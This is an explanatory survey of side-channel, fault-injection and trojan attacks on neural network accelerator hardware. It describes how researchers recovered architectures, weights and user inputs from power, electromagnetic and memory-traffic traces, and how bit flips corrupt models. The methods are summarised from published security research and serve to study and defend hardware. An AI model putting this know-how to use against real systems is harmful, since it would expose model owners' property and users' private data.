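# Security of neural network accelerator hardware, and how new model architectures create new vulnerabilities

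## What is a neural network accelerator, and what would an attacker want from it?

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that runs deep neural networks quickly. A deep neural network is a long chain of arithmetic steps called layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by *weights*, which are numbers learned in training, then adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The values the network computes from a particular input, such as a photograph or a sentence, are its *activations*.

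Ordinary processors can do this work, but they are slow and use a lot of electricity. Google began designing its own accelerator, the TPU, after a 2013 projection that three minutes of voice search a day per user would force it to double its data centres (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Graphics processors (GPUs) now do the same job, and so do FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can rewire after purchase. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) names Nvidia and Google as the dominant suppliers. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, while cameras and drones contain much smaller accelerators.

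All of these are physical objects that draw current, give off radio waves, take time to compute and hold data as electric charge. Even without a software bug, an attacker may learn about the data by measuring these effects, which engineers call *side channels*, or change the data by disturbing the chip or its memory, which is called *fault injection*.

### One matrix multiplication, from memory and back

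A layer that turns 4,096 input numbers into 16,384 output numbers has about 67 million weights, arranged in a table called a matrix. To run the layer once, the chip performs one multiplication and one addition for each weight. To run it on a batch of inputs, the chip repeats those 67 million steps for every input, which amounts to multiplying two matrices.

The weights start in off-chip memory, the DRAM outside the accelerator die. This memory either sits beside the chip (GDDR) or is stacked inside the same package (HBM). It is much larger than the memory on the die. The TPU 8t, for example, has 216 gigabytes of HBM and 128 megabytes of on-chip memory (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). According to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), one DRAM access uses about a hundred times as much energy as an access to a small on-chip memory. AlexNet, an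 early image-recognition network, would need nearly 3 billion DRAM accesses to process one image if every operand came from outside the die. Reusing each fetched number as often as possible cuts this to 61 million.

So the chip works in *tiles*, blocks of the matrix small enough to keep close to the arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* follows the data through a TPU, and on a TPU v5e our layer would go like this:

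1. The chip copies a tile of 128 by 128 weights, with the activations that belong to it, from HBM into an on-chip buffer.
2. It loads the tile into a grid of 128 by 128 *processing elements*, small arithmetic units that all work in parallel. Each one holds a single weight.
3. The activations move through the grid. Every processing element multiplies the passing activation by its weight, adds the partial sum from the neighbour above and hands the result down.
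4. Sums come out at the edge of the grid. The chip combines them with the sums from other tiles, applies the layer's simple function and writes the results back to memory, where they become the next layer's input.

The layer measures 128 by 32 tiles. While the grid works on one tile, the chip fetches the next. A TPU v5e takes about 80 microseconds to read all 67 million weights at one byte each. If the batch holds fewer than roughly 270 inputs, the grid finishes each tile before the next one arrives and has to wait. Such a computation is called *memory-bound*. It is *compute-bound* if the weights arrive before the grid is ready for them.

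According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, GPUs divide the output matrix into tiles and give each tile to a group of threads. Tiles of 256 by 128 values are the most efficient. Every tile requires the same amount of arithmetic, even if it extends past the edge of the matrix and is mostly empty. In NVIDIA's example, widening a matrix from 136 to 256 columns does not change the running time.

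In the classic design, nothing in this sequence depends on the values of the numbers. The network's shape is known in advance, so a compiler can fix the whole schedule of copies and multiplications before the first input arrives. The first TPU received its instructions from the host computer, and its control logic took up 2% of the die. The running time and memory traffic of such a machine depend on the network's shape and hardly at all on its weights or input, which is one reason researchers expected accelerators to be hard to attack. In *data-dependent execution*, by contrast, the time, memory accesses or power vary with the data. Power varies this way to some degree in any chip, and time and memory accesses began to do so as networks changed.

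### What the chips have to run

Neural networks at the time of the first TPU were small, with between 5 and 100 million weights. Hardware architects cared most about *convolutional networks*, which slide a small block of weights across an image and reuse it at every position. Convolutional networks made up only 5% of Google's TPU workload in 2016, but many of the early attacks targeted them.

Two ways of shrinking a network came next. *Pruning* replaces weights that contribute little with zeros, and a network with many zeros is called *sparse*. Hardware can skip the zeros, so the amount of work it does depends on how many there are and where they are. Jouppi and colleagues left support for sparsity out of the first TPU to deploy it sooner, but said it would have high priority in later designs. *Quantisation* stores each number in fewer bits. Multiplying 8-bit integers takes about a sixth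 of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. The TPU 8t supports floating-point numbers as short as 4 bits.

The *transformer*, the type of network behind today's chatbots, changed the accelerator's workload. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and relates each token to the earlier ones in a step called attention. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) distinguishes two phases in answering a prompt, which often run on different servers. In the first, *prefill*, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens at once, in large matrix multiplications much like the one above. In the second, *decode*, it produces the answer one token at a time and must read the weights again for each token. Reading 200 billion weights spread over 32 TPUs takes about 10 milliseconds, so each token takes at least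 that long.

The system stores intermediate results of attention for all earlier tokens in the *KV cache* (for "keys" and "values") so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the conversation. In long conversations it is about as large as the weights or larger, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and the chip has to read it again at every step. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that models that reason at length before they answer spend almost all their time in this phase. The cache is a new kind of target for an attacker because it is large, stays in memory for as long as the conversation lasts, and holds data derived from one user's text.

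A *mixture of experts* model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The text therefore affects which weights the chip reads and often which chip does the work. Gupta and Mugazambi give the resulting traffic between chips as a reason for rewiring the TPU 8i, where a message between any two of 1,024 chips needs at most 7 hops instead of 16.

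Finally, cloud providers let several customers' workloads share an accelerator, which is called *multi-tenancy*. Even a single chatbot service processes many users' conversations in a batch on one chip, so that each weight the chip fetches can be used for all of them. Each conversation in the batch has its own KV cache.

### What there is to steal, corrupt or stop

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) classifies what is at risk by the three usual properties of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

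Confidentiality means keeping an accelerator's secrets from an attacker, including the model's weights, its architecture and the user's input. The weights are expensive to produce. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training a model on the scale of GPT-4, and a thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. Weights can also retain pieces of their training data, such as medical records, so a stolen model may expose people who never used it. The architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers, is less valuable than the weights but easier to steal. It is still valuable property, and many attacks on the weights require knowing it. An attacker may need to learn very little about a user's input to violate their privacy. If a hospital's network sorts patients by disease, the category it assigns to a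 patient is already private health information.

Integrity means that the network computes what its developer intended. Lee and colleagues reproduce an example from an attack on an object detector, a network that locates and names objects in a picture. The intact model correctly found a person and a horse in a photograph. After the attackers flipped 30 bits in its stored weights, it reported a chair. An accelerator that serves a finished model normally doesn't rewrite the weights, so a flipped bit affects every later request until someone notices and reloads the model. During training the damage is often smaller, because the weights keep changing and can recover.

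Availability means that the service responds when someone needs it. An attacker can disrupt it by flooding an accelerator with requests, draining a portable device's battery or making the hardware stall. An outage is a nuisance for a web service but dangerous in a self-driving car, which relies on its vision network to determine when to brake.

The last two properties are hard to separate in practice, because a network that gives random answers is effectively out of service for its users. Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, report that a small number of changes to the hardware can cause severe loss of accuracy, targeted misclassification or denial of service.

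The difficulty of these attacks depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, as anyone who has downloaded a public model does, while a *black-box* attacker knows neither. The detector attack was white-box, because the attackers needed this knowledge to work out which 30 bits would do the most harm. An attacker trying to steal the weights can't be a white-box attacker, who would already have them, but many published attacks of this kind assume that the attacker knows the architecture.

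### Where the attacker stands

Lee and colleagues divide hardware attacks by how much of the machine the defender can still trust, and arrive at three positions.

In the mildest case, the attacker can reach **only the off-chip parts**, the DRAM and the bus that connects it to the accelerator. DRAM keeps its contents for a while after the power goes off, so an attacker may be able to remove the memory and read it in another machine, which is called a *cold-boot* attack. A probe on the bus shows which addresses the chip reads and writes, and when. The attacker can also flip bits with a laser, an electromagnetic pulse, or *Rowhammer*, which disturbs a row of DRAM cells by activating neighbouring rows very frequently. If the memory is HBM, the bus runs inside the package and an attacker cannot easily tap it, so some security designs for GPUs trust HBM as if it were part of the die. Many consumer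 GPUs and small accelerators still use separate memory chips.

In the second position, the attacker can observe or disturb **the chip itself**. Its power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and timing correlate with the data or the operations. To disturb the chip, the attacker can alter its clock or supply voltage. If a clock pulse comes too early or the voltage drops for an instant, a circuit does not finish its calculation in time and passes on a wrong value. With enough equipment, an attacker can also open the package and put a needle on an internal wire or photograph the chip layer by layer.

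The third position is **in the design or manufacturing process**. Someone involved in either can hide a *hardware trojan* in the chip, a small malicious circuit that stays inactive until a rare event triggers it, then leaks data, falsifies results or drains the battery. Chip companies buy circuit blocks from other firms and send their designs to outside foundries, so many people have the opportunity to insert one. Ordinary factory tests are unlikely to activate a trojan if its trigger is rare enough.

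These positions do not settle what kind of access the attacker needs, and the literature uses the terms for access loosely. *Physical access* is clear enough: the attacker can touch the device or bring a probe close to it. This is the natural assumption for a camera, a drone or a car, which the attacker may own. In a data centre, it used to mean an insider at the cloud company. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, notes that customers can now install TPUs in their own buildings. This means more people could get physical access to one.

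Lee and colleagues and Mohammadi and colleagues call an attack remote if the attacker does not touch the hardware. This definition covers two kinds of attacker with very different access. A *co-tenant* runs programs on the same machine as the victim, usually by renting a share of it. A co-tenant can time a shared cache, read a power meter that the manufacturer exposes to software, or, on a shared FPGA, build a circuit that senses the victim's use of current. A circuit that draws power in bursts can also cause glitches by pulling down the victim's voltage. A *purely remote* attacker can only send requests to the service, read the answers and measure how long they take, as any customer can. An attack that works for a co-tenant is weak evidence of what a stranger on the internet can do. A cloud provider can also stop co-tenant attacks by not sharing the chip, though this costs more.

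An attacker outside all three positions could instead target the host processor, the ordinary computer that the accelerator is plugged into and normally works for. On a TPU, the host feeds in the data and collects the results, as Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes, and in the first TPU the host's driver software also wrote the weights into the accelerator's memory. Whoever controls the host's operating system may therefore be able to copy the model and the users' data without attacking the accelerator. So trusted execution environments, which use hardware isolation and encryption to protect a computation even from the machine's owner, have to cover the host too. When Google built its first confidential TPU system in 2026, it paired the accelerator with AMD processors instead of its own Axion chips. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, this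 was probably because Google's audited software for confidential computing ran only on x86, the processor family that includes AMD's chips.

The relevant attacks here are those on the accelerator, its memory and its manufacture, though the boundary is not perfectly clear. In one of the off-chip attacks that Lee and colleagues describe, the attackers recovered a working model from a commercial edge accelerator by chilling and reading out the host's memory.

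## Why were accelerators expected to be hard to attack?

For decades, researchers have attacked ordinary processors and cipher chips, which encrypt data with a secret key. Lee and colleagues compare accelerators with both and describe five properties that often make an accelerator harder to attack. It follows a fixed schedule, runs many arithmetic units at once, holds a very large secret, tolerates small random errors, and runs no standard algorithm that an attacker could assume. Each property depends partly on the network the chip is running, so a new kind of network can weaken that property even if the chip stays the same.

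For comparison, the textbook attack on a cipher chip recovers the key one byte at a time. The standard cipher AES-128 has a 128-bit key, and nobody can try all 2^128 possible keys. But *Power Analysis Attacks* (Nagpal, 2024) explains that the cipher's first steps handle the key as 16 separate bytes, each with only 256 possible values. The attacker gives the chip many known inputs and records its power consumption for each one in a *trace*. For each possible value of one key byte, the attacker calculates the number the chip would have computed at a certain step and predicts the power consumption from that number, usually by counting its 1 bits. The value whose predictions correlate best with the measurements is probably the right one. Recovering the whole key this way takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 tests.

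The correlation can be weak. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) describes a smart card experiment in which one bit of an intermediate result shifted the average power reading from 121.9 to 116.9, while individual readings scattered by about 10 in either direction. A single trace could not reveal the bit, but 4,000 traces made the difference obvious. On an FPGA, the same method recovered a complete key in 125 seconds.

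### A fixed schedule

A program on an ordinary processor often does different work depending on its data. Kocher and colleagues show a device running the RSA cipher that did a squaring for every key bit and an extra multiplication only if the bit was 1. The multiplications appeared as taller peaks, so the key could be read from a single trace. Neural networks on some microcontrollers have a similar weakness, because the time taken to do floating-point arithmetic, or to replace a negative value with zero, depends on the values involved.

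On an accelerator with the fixed schedule described earlier, dedicated circuits do these steps in a constant number of clock cycles. According to Lee and colleagues, this leaves only coarse timing information, such as how many cycles a whole layer takes. This assumes that the model requires every multiplication to be done, whatever the values are.

Even where that holds, it only protects against attacks that exploit timing and memory accesses. In a companion lecture on countermeasures, Nagpal (2024) points out that constant running time does not stop power analysis. It may even help the attacker, who has to align the power traces so that the same operation falls at the same instant in each, because a fixed schedule leaves them mostly aligned already.

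### Many units at once

A power meter measures the whole chip, so the attacker sees one unit's contribution mixed with those of all the others. An idealised calculation shows how much this hides. Suppose that N units each draw a randomly varying amount of power with the same variance σ², that they vary independently, and that there is no other noise. The total then has variance Nσ². One unit's covariance with the total is just its own variance, σ², so the correlation is

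σ² / (σ × √N σ) = 1/√N.

The random error in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of traces, so a correlation that is √N times weaker takes about N times as many traces to detect. In an array of 128 by 128 processing elements, N is 16,384, so the correlation is 1/128, or about 0.008, and the attacker needs roughly 16,000 times as many traces as for a single unit.

Slides from the Belgian university UCLouvain apply a general form of this rule to cipher chips. In their example, an attacker needs 10 traces to break an AES circuit that processes 8 bits at a time. By the same rule, breaking a circuit that processes all 128 bits at once would take about 160 traces.

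If attacking a lone unit required 1,000 traces, a factor of 16,000 would raise that to 16 million for the full array. A TPU v5e takes about 80 microseconds to run the layer of 67 million weights described earlier with a small batch, so it could complete that many runs in about 22 minutes, though recording them would take much longer. In this idealised case, parallelism increases the number of traces needed but does not rule out the attack.

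Real units are not fully independent, and some are more active than others. *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (2021) reports correlations between eight processing elements in an array. Most were close to zero, but one pair that received the same inputs had a correlation of 0.29, which interferes with the attack.

*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst et al., 2026) studies the extreme case, in which every unit multiplies the same input by a different weight. In simulation, the correlation for the correct weight levelled off between about 0.4 and 0.5, much higher than the 0.18 that the idealised 1/√N rule predicts for 30 units. The attack still fails, because all the products depend on the same input and wrong guesses correlate just as well. Beyond about 15 units, a wrong guess correlated better than the right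 one even without measurement noise, so collecting more traces would not help. On an FPGA, the attack recovered the weights from one unit after about 20,000 traces but failed with eight or more units even after 100,000. With that many units, an attacker would need a probe small enough to pick up the radiation from just a few of them.

Parallelism can thus be a much better defence than the calculation suggests, but its strength depends on how the chip supplies data to its units. Brosch and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can compensate by taking more measurements if the units work on independent inputs. They also caution that their result may not apply to systolic arrays, grids like the TPU's in which data move from one unit to the next, because different units may be handling different inputs at the same time.

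Attacks are easier when some processing elements are less active than others. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) describes a simulated attack on a small systolic array in which the attacker could choose the inputs. By setting whole columns of the input to zero, the attacker made most of the processing elements inactive and could recover all nine weights from fewer than 15 traces. The parallelism argument therefore depends on the network keeping the array full of nonzero and mostly unrelated numbers.

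### A very large secret

The second idealised calculation compares the size of a model's weights with that of an encryption key. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, has 64 billion secret bits, 500 million times as many as the 128 in an AES-128 key. The calculation is idealised because the bits of trained weights are not all equally unpredictable or equally necessary to a thief.

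It also overstates the difficulty by assuming that the attacker must guess the whole model at once. The attack on AES works because the attacker can solve for one byte at a time, and Kocher and colleagues note that the same traces can be used for all 16 bytes. If an attacker could solve for a network's weights one at a time in the same way, 8 billion weights with 256 possible values each would take about 2 trillion tests. That is a lot of computing, but the work grows in proportion to the number of weights, whereas the work of guessing the whole model at once would double with each additional bit.

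A network's weights are also harder to recover than a cipher key because each test requires knowing the numbers that went into the multiplication. The attacker may know the input to the first layer, but must recover that layer's weights before calculating the input to the second, and any mistakes carry over into later layers. Lee and colleagues found that attempts to recover weights from accelerators had mostly needed very restrictive assumptions to be accurate, and that many attackers had settled for smaller secrets such as the architecture.

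This property assumes that the weights are secret in the first place, and that the attacker wants most of them.

### Tolerance of small errors

A neural network usually gives nearly the same answer after small random changes to its weights or inputs, whereas one flipped bit in a cipher key affects every later operation and makes the output useless. Hardware designers already rely on neural networks' tolerance to save energy with approximate or analogue circuits. An attacker who flips bits at random may therefore achieve very little, and has to calculate which bits would do the most damage, as the white-box attackers of the object detector did.

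Lee and colleagues make an exception for floating-point numbers, which store a value's scale in a separate field called the exponent. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. In an 8-bit integer format, a single flip can change a weight by at most half of the format's range. The argument assumes that errors are random and that the number format limits their size.

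The same tolerance makes theft easier. A thief who copies the weights with small errors can still have a working model, whereas an AES key with one wrong bit is useless until the thief finds and corrects the error.

### No standard algorithm

In the textbook attack on AES, the attacker can predict the power for each guess of the key because the cipher is public and they know exactly what it computes. Neural networks differ in their layers, the number of bits they use and the pattern of their zeros, and a black-box attacker has to find all this out before testing any weights. The attacker also may not know how a commercial accelerator schedules its work, and therefore which multiplications happen at the same time.

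The assumption is that networks vary and that their owners keep the designs secret. This was more plausible when each developer arranged convolutional layers differently than it is for today's language models.

### Which changes in models could undo this?

Lee and colleagues end their survey by warning that "as DNNs are rapidly evolving, new challenges and vulnerabilities can arise." They are mainly concerned about the size of language models, which defences have to protect without slowing them down too much. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) already treats accelerators as attractive targets for side channels, fault injection and trojans. One reason it gives is that attackers could gain valuable weights and sensitive activations, which could be true even if the attacks were difficult. But it also lists "rich microarchitectural side effects", which fits poorly with the view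 that an accelerator's timing reveals almost nothing.

The assumptions behind the five properties suggest more specific hypotheses, which have to be tested against evidence from real models and chips.

**Skipped work** should weaken the protection from a fixed schedule, because running time and memory accesses may then depend on the zeros in a sparse network or on the router's choices in a mixture of experts. It could also weaken the protection from parallelism. If nine out of ten units in the 128 by 128 array fell idle, N would drop to about 1,640 in the idealised calculation, and the attacker would need a tenth as many traces. A chip that immediately gave the idle units other work would keep the protection from parallelism, but its timing would still vary.

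**Openly published weights** leave nothing to steal from a company that runs the model unchanged. Instead of extracting 64 billion secret bits, an attacker only has to find out which model is running, and picking one out of a thousand public models takes only about 10 bits of information. Anyone who identifies the model also becomes a white-box attacker, who can work out the most damaging bit flips on a private copy.

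Even when the weights are published, users' inputs are still secret, so the attacker knows the weights but not the input. The textbook attack may still fail here because it needs many traces with the same secret, which is why Nagpal lists changing the key after every two encryptions as a defence. Weights stay the same for months, which gives an attacker time to collect traces, but a user may send a given prompt only once. Published weights should therefore help an attacker most where a single run reveals something useful.

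**Standard transformer designs** should make the missing algorithm easier to guess. Most language models repeat one kind of block, often dozens of times, and differ mainly in the number and width of the blocks. Kocher and colleagues show how such repetition can reveal an algorithm. In a trace from a smart card, a pattern that occurred 16 times was a clue that the card was running the cipher DES. An attacker who expects a transformer might only need to find a few dimensions instead of reconstructing an unknown network. The number format and the chip's schedule could still be obstacles.

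**Low-bit number formats** have less predictable effects. Brosch and colleagues argue that the number of bits per weight changes how many candidates an attacker has to test, but not whether the attacker can tell them apart. A 4-bit weight has 16 candidates instead of the 256 for an 8-bit weight, which reduces the 2 trillion tests to 128 billion. Integer formats also prevent the catastrophic exponent flips that fault injection can cause, but each remaining bit matters more. A random bit flip changes an 8-bit integer by about 12% of its range on average, and a 4-bit integer by about 23%. Whether the network as a whole becomes more fragile depends on how it was trained and which bits the attacker can reach.

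## How much of a network can be recovered by watching the chip?

On chips that do the same work for every input, attackers have recovered nearly complete architectures, but usually only a small share of the weights. The architecture determines how many bytes the chip moves and how long each layer takes, and both are fairly easy to measure. A single weight only affects how many transistors switch at certain moments, in a few of many units. (Chips that skip zeros leak more about the weights, but the networks here all run on a fixed schedule.)

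### Memory traffic

Most networks are too large for the memory on the die, so the accelerator writes a layer's output to off-chip memory and reads it back as the next layer's input. In 2018, Hua, Zhang and Suh used this traffic to reconstruct convolutional networks. Encrypting the data does not prevent the attack, because an observer on the bus still sees which addresses the chip uses and whether it reads or writes. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, describe the method, which goes roughly like this:

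1. Addresses that the chip reads but never writes hold weights. Addresses that it writes and later reads hold activations.
2. When the chip starts reading what the previous layer wrote, a new layer has begun.
3. The chip keeps each array in one continuous block of memory, so the range of addresses gives the size of the layer's weights, input and output.
4. The attacker lists the layer shapes that fit these sizes and rules out any that would need too many or too few multiplications for the time the layer took.
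5. If several complete networks remain, the attacker trains each of them briefly and discards those with poor accuracy.

Suppose that every value takes up one byte, and that the attacker knows from the previous layer that the input has 64 channels, meaning 64 values at each position in the image. The chip reads 36,864 bytes of weights. A layer with N output channels and K × K kernels (the small blocks of weights that slide across the image) has K × K × 64 × N weights, so K² × N must equal 576. Both 3 × 3 kernels with 64 output channels and 1 × 1 kernels with 576 output channels fit. The chip then writes 200,704 bytes of output. This matches the 3 × 3 kernels, since 56 × 56 × 64 is exactly 200,704. It rules out the 1 × 1 kernels, since each of the 576 channels would have 348.4 values, which is not a whole number.

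Sizes alone don't always identify the layer. A layer with 6 by 6 kernels and 16 outputs also matches both numbers if each output measures 112 by 112. But that layer would need 462 million multiplications instead of 116 million and take about four times as long, so the running time rules it out.

Hua, Zhang and Suh narrowed AlexNet to 24 possible structures. For SqueezeNet, a later network built from repeated modules, they found 329 possible structures, or nine if they assumed that all the modules were identical. Transformers should be even easier to recover, because they repeat one block throughout and have no kernel sizes to guess. If the layer of 67 million weights described earlier processed a single input, the chip would read 4,096 bytes of activations and write 16,384, which match the two dimensions of the weight matrix.

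The hard part is getting the memory addresses. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay note in *AI Attacks AI* that the 2018 attack ran on an accelerator the attack's developers had designed themselves, and used a hardware trojan to collect the memory trace. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) extends the approach to designs that reuse data heavily on the chip, and recovers the structures of LeNet, AlexNet and VGG16.

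*Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) shows that the amount of memory traffic over time can reveal a model's structure even if both the data and the addresses are encrypted. Another tenant on the same memory bus can estimate this amount from how much its own accesses slow down. This matters for chips with HBM, because their memory bus is hard to probe physically but tenants may still compete for it. Defences can disguise the traffic, but they slow the chip down.

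### Three ways to read a power trace

Memory traffic of this kind does not reveal the values of the weights, since a weight of 3 takes up as much space as a weight of 7. To find them, an attacker has to measure something that varies with the data, such as power consumption or electromagnetic radiation.

The crudest method is *simple power analysis*, in which the attacker inspects one or a few power traces by eye or with basic signal processing. Layers often appear as separate stretches of the trace with different shapes, so the attacker can count them and perhaps tell a convolution from other operations. The attacker needs little more than a rough idea of what each kind of layer looks like, but can rarely recover individual numbers this way.

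*Correlation power analysis*, the statistical attack described earlier for AES, works equally well on electromagnetic traces. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues explain in *BarraCUDA* (2023) that it works on neural networks because a chip cannot add up all the products in a layer at once. The chip keeps a running sum in a register and adds one or a few products at a time, and overwriting the register takes more energy when more of its bits change.

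Suppose the running sum is 12 and the next input is 5. If the weight is 2, the new sum is 22, and three bits of the register change. If the weight is 3, the new sum is 27, and four bits change. One measurement is far too noisy to show the difference, so the attacker repeats the measurement with many different inputs and keeps the guess whose predictions correlate best with the traces. The recovered weight gives the starting sum for attacking the next weight. The attacker must therefore know the inputs, the architecture, the number format and the order in which the chip adds the products. Horvath and colleagues had to work out this order from NVIDIA's compiled code.

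*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) describes *profiled attacks*, in which the attacker has an exact copy of the victim's device and full control over it. The attacker runs known networks on the copy and records their traces as templates, or trains a classifier on them, then looks for the best match to the victim's trace. This requires fewer assumptions about the chip's internal workings. However, a trained classifier can only choose among the answers it has seen, so it will misidentify any layer missing from its training data.

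### From microcontrollers to commercial accelerators

Early attacks were on easy targets. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) measured the timing and electromagnetic radiation of neural networks running on two microcontrollers, small general-purpose processors that perform one operation after another. They did not interfere with the devices. *SCA Strikes Back*, by the same group, recounts that they fed in known random inputs and recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions (the simple functions applied to each sum) and the weights. They needed no training data. But according to Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, the attack did not identify some details of convolutional layers, such as kernel size, and failed to extract the weights on the 32-bit processor. The experiment showed that networks leak in the same way as ciphers, but it did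 not test the protection that parallel hardware offers.

Gupta and colleagues studied NVDLA, an accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published and uses in its Jetson Xavier modules. They built the smallest version, which applies eight kernels in parallel, on an FPGA board made for side-channel research, with Linux running alongside it. They trained neural networks on the accelerator's power traces and timing, then used these networks to attack LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The attack recovered various features of LeNet's architecture with over 95% accuracy. It required physical access and many example networks for training, and Kurian and colleagues point out that it covered only shallow networks and did not recover activation functions.

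Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for cameras and similar devices, was harder to attack because its internal design is secret. Kurian and colleagues removed the fan and heat sink from a development board and measured the radiation above each square of a 10 by 10 grid on the chip's surface. They identified the clock frequency from a strong signal at 500 MHz. If the chip has 64 by 64 multipliers, as other researchers had assumed, this frequency fits Google's claim of 4 trillion operations per second.

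One attack was designed to identify networks that nobody had profiled in advance. Each layer had 5,528 possible configurations, so a classifier for two consecutive layers would have to distinguish about 30 million combinations. The attack instead identifies one layer at a time. For the first layer, it runs every configuration on the chip, records one trace of each and chooses the configuration whose trace best matches the victim's. It then fixes that layer and does the same for the second. The total time grows in proportion to the number of layers, at about three hours per layer. MobileNet V1, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest network tested, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

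Kurian and colleagues correctly recovered 99.91% of the architectural details across 18 real vision networks. A typical error was to report 963 neurons in a layer that had 965. This is the most convincing recovery of an architecture from a commercial accelerator, but it relied on an attacker who could load their own models onto the device, feed inputs to the victim's model and set a pin to signal the start of each run. Many networks have shortcuts that combine the outputs of distant layers, and the researchers could not tell from the traces which layers these outputs came from. In some cases they could find out by setting the victim's weights to zero, but they did not show how an attacker would do that. They calculated their accuracy figures on the assumption that the attacker had guessed these connections correctly.

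### Why the weights are harder

Kurian and colleagues did not try to recover any weights, which would have been a different task because it requires far more information. Choosing among 5,528 configurations takes about 12.4 bits of information per layer, while even a tiny convolutional layer with 288 weights of 8 bits each contains 2,304 secret bits.

Weights also leave a much weaker signal than layer shapes do. A layer's shape affects the trace for as long as the layer runs, which is thousands of measurements on the Edge TPU, so the noise largely averages out within one trace. A weight affects the trace only during the few clock cycles in which the chip uses it, so the attacker has to average many precisely aligned traces. Finally, an attacker can test a guess about the architecture by running it on the same kind of chip, without the exact inputs that every test of a weight requires.

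Despite these difficulties, Horvath and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) extracted weights from two NVIDIA Jetson modules, small computers with a built-in GPU. They removed the heat sinks, placed a probe next to capacitors in the power supply, and used a second device of the same type to learn when each weight leaked. On the older Jetson Nano, they needed up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to collect and another day or two to align. Collection on the newer Orin Nano took one day.

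After that, each weight took five or six minutes to compute. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years, although the work is easy to divide among many machines. The demonstration covered one kernel from each of the first two convolutional layers of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, with randomly chosen weights. It showed that an edge GPU leaks its weights, and left extracting a whole network as a matter of computing time. Mohammadi and colleagues mention an attack, NNLeak, that did extract full models from an accelerator, using correlation analysis in several stages.

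### New results on tensor cores and language models

The Jetson attack targeted the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. Current networks mostly use *tensor cores*, which multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once. This greater parallelism should make a single weight harder to detect. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) still recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small convolutional network running on the tensor cores of an Orin Nano.

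The main idea was to exploit the parallelism. One tensor-core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs, so an attacker who guesses this weight can predict the bit changes in 16 registers and add them up, instead of predicting one register and treating the other 15 as noise. In the idealised calculation from the previous section, predicting n of N equally active and independent units, rather than one, raises the correlation from 1/√N to √(n/N) and reduces the number of traces needed by a factor of n, in this case 16.

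Brosch and colleagues studied the opposite case, where the units shared an input instead of a weight, and the attack failed. Whether parallelism protects the weights may therefore depend on what the units share. Sharing a weight is very common, both in batches and in convolutional layers.

The Kraken attack took 100,000 to 300,000 traces per weight on average (the paper gives both figures), compared with millions in the earlier work. Combining measurements from several moments when the chip used the same weight reduced this to about 10,000 in one example. However, each result in a register depended on four weights. Guessing all four together would mean testing about 4 billion combinations, so the attack set three of the four inputs to zero, which left only 256 possible values to test for the remaining weight.

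An attacker can choose inputs less freely in a language model, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first matrix multiplication. The researchers nevertheless looked for leakage from Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, running on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They left the card intact and picked up its signal with an antenna. They could count the tokens that the model generated and see that larger batches took longer.

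They then tried to identify single weights from a metre away, through a pane of glass. They assumed they already knew the seven preceding weights and had 5,106 candidates for the eighth. With 2 million traces, they ranked the correct value first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. These ranks are far better than chance, so the radiation carries information about the weights. But this falls far short of recovering a whole model, and the researchers call the attack impractical for now.

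They argue that a thief might not need all the weights. Many companies adapt a public model with *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Only the added weights would then be secret, which is a good reason to worry about even slow attacks. However, the experiment did not extract any LoRA weights. The proposed method for language models would also require up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) guesses per weight and a way to hold the other inputs constant.

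### Recovering the user's input

The same measurements can reveal the user's inputs instead of the model. *I Know What You See* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2018) reconstructed images of handwritten digits from the power traces of an FPGA accelerator, and up to 89% of them were recognisable as the correct digit. The attack did not need the weights, but Liu and colleagues note that it assumed knowledge of the network's structure and the image size. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026) presented an electromagnetic attack that recovers inputs from the Edge TPU, the chip from which Kurian and colleagues had extracted network architectures.

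### Does the attacker have to be near the chip?

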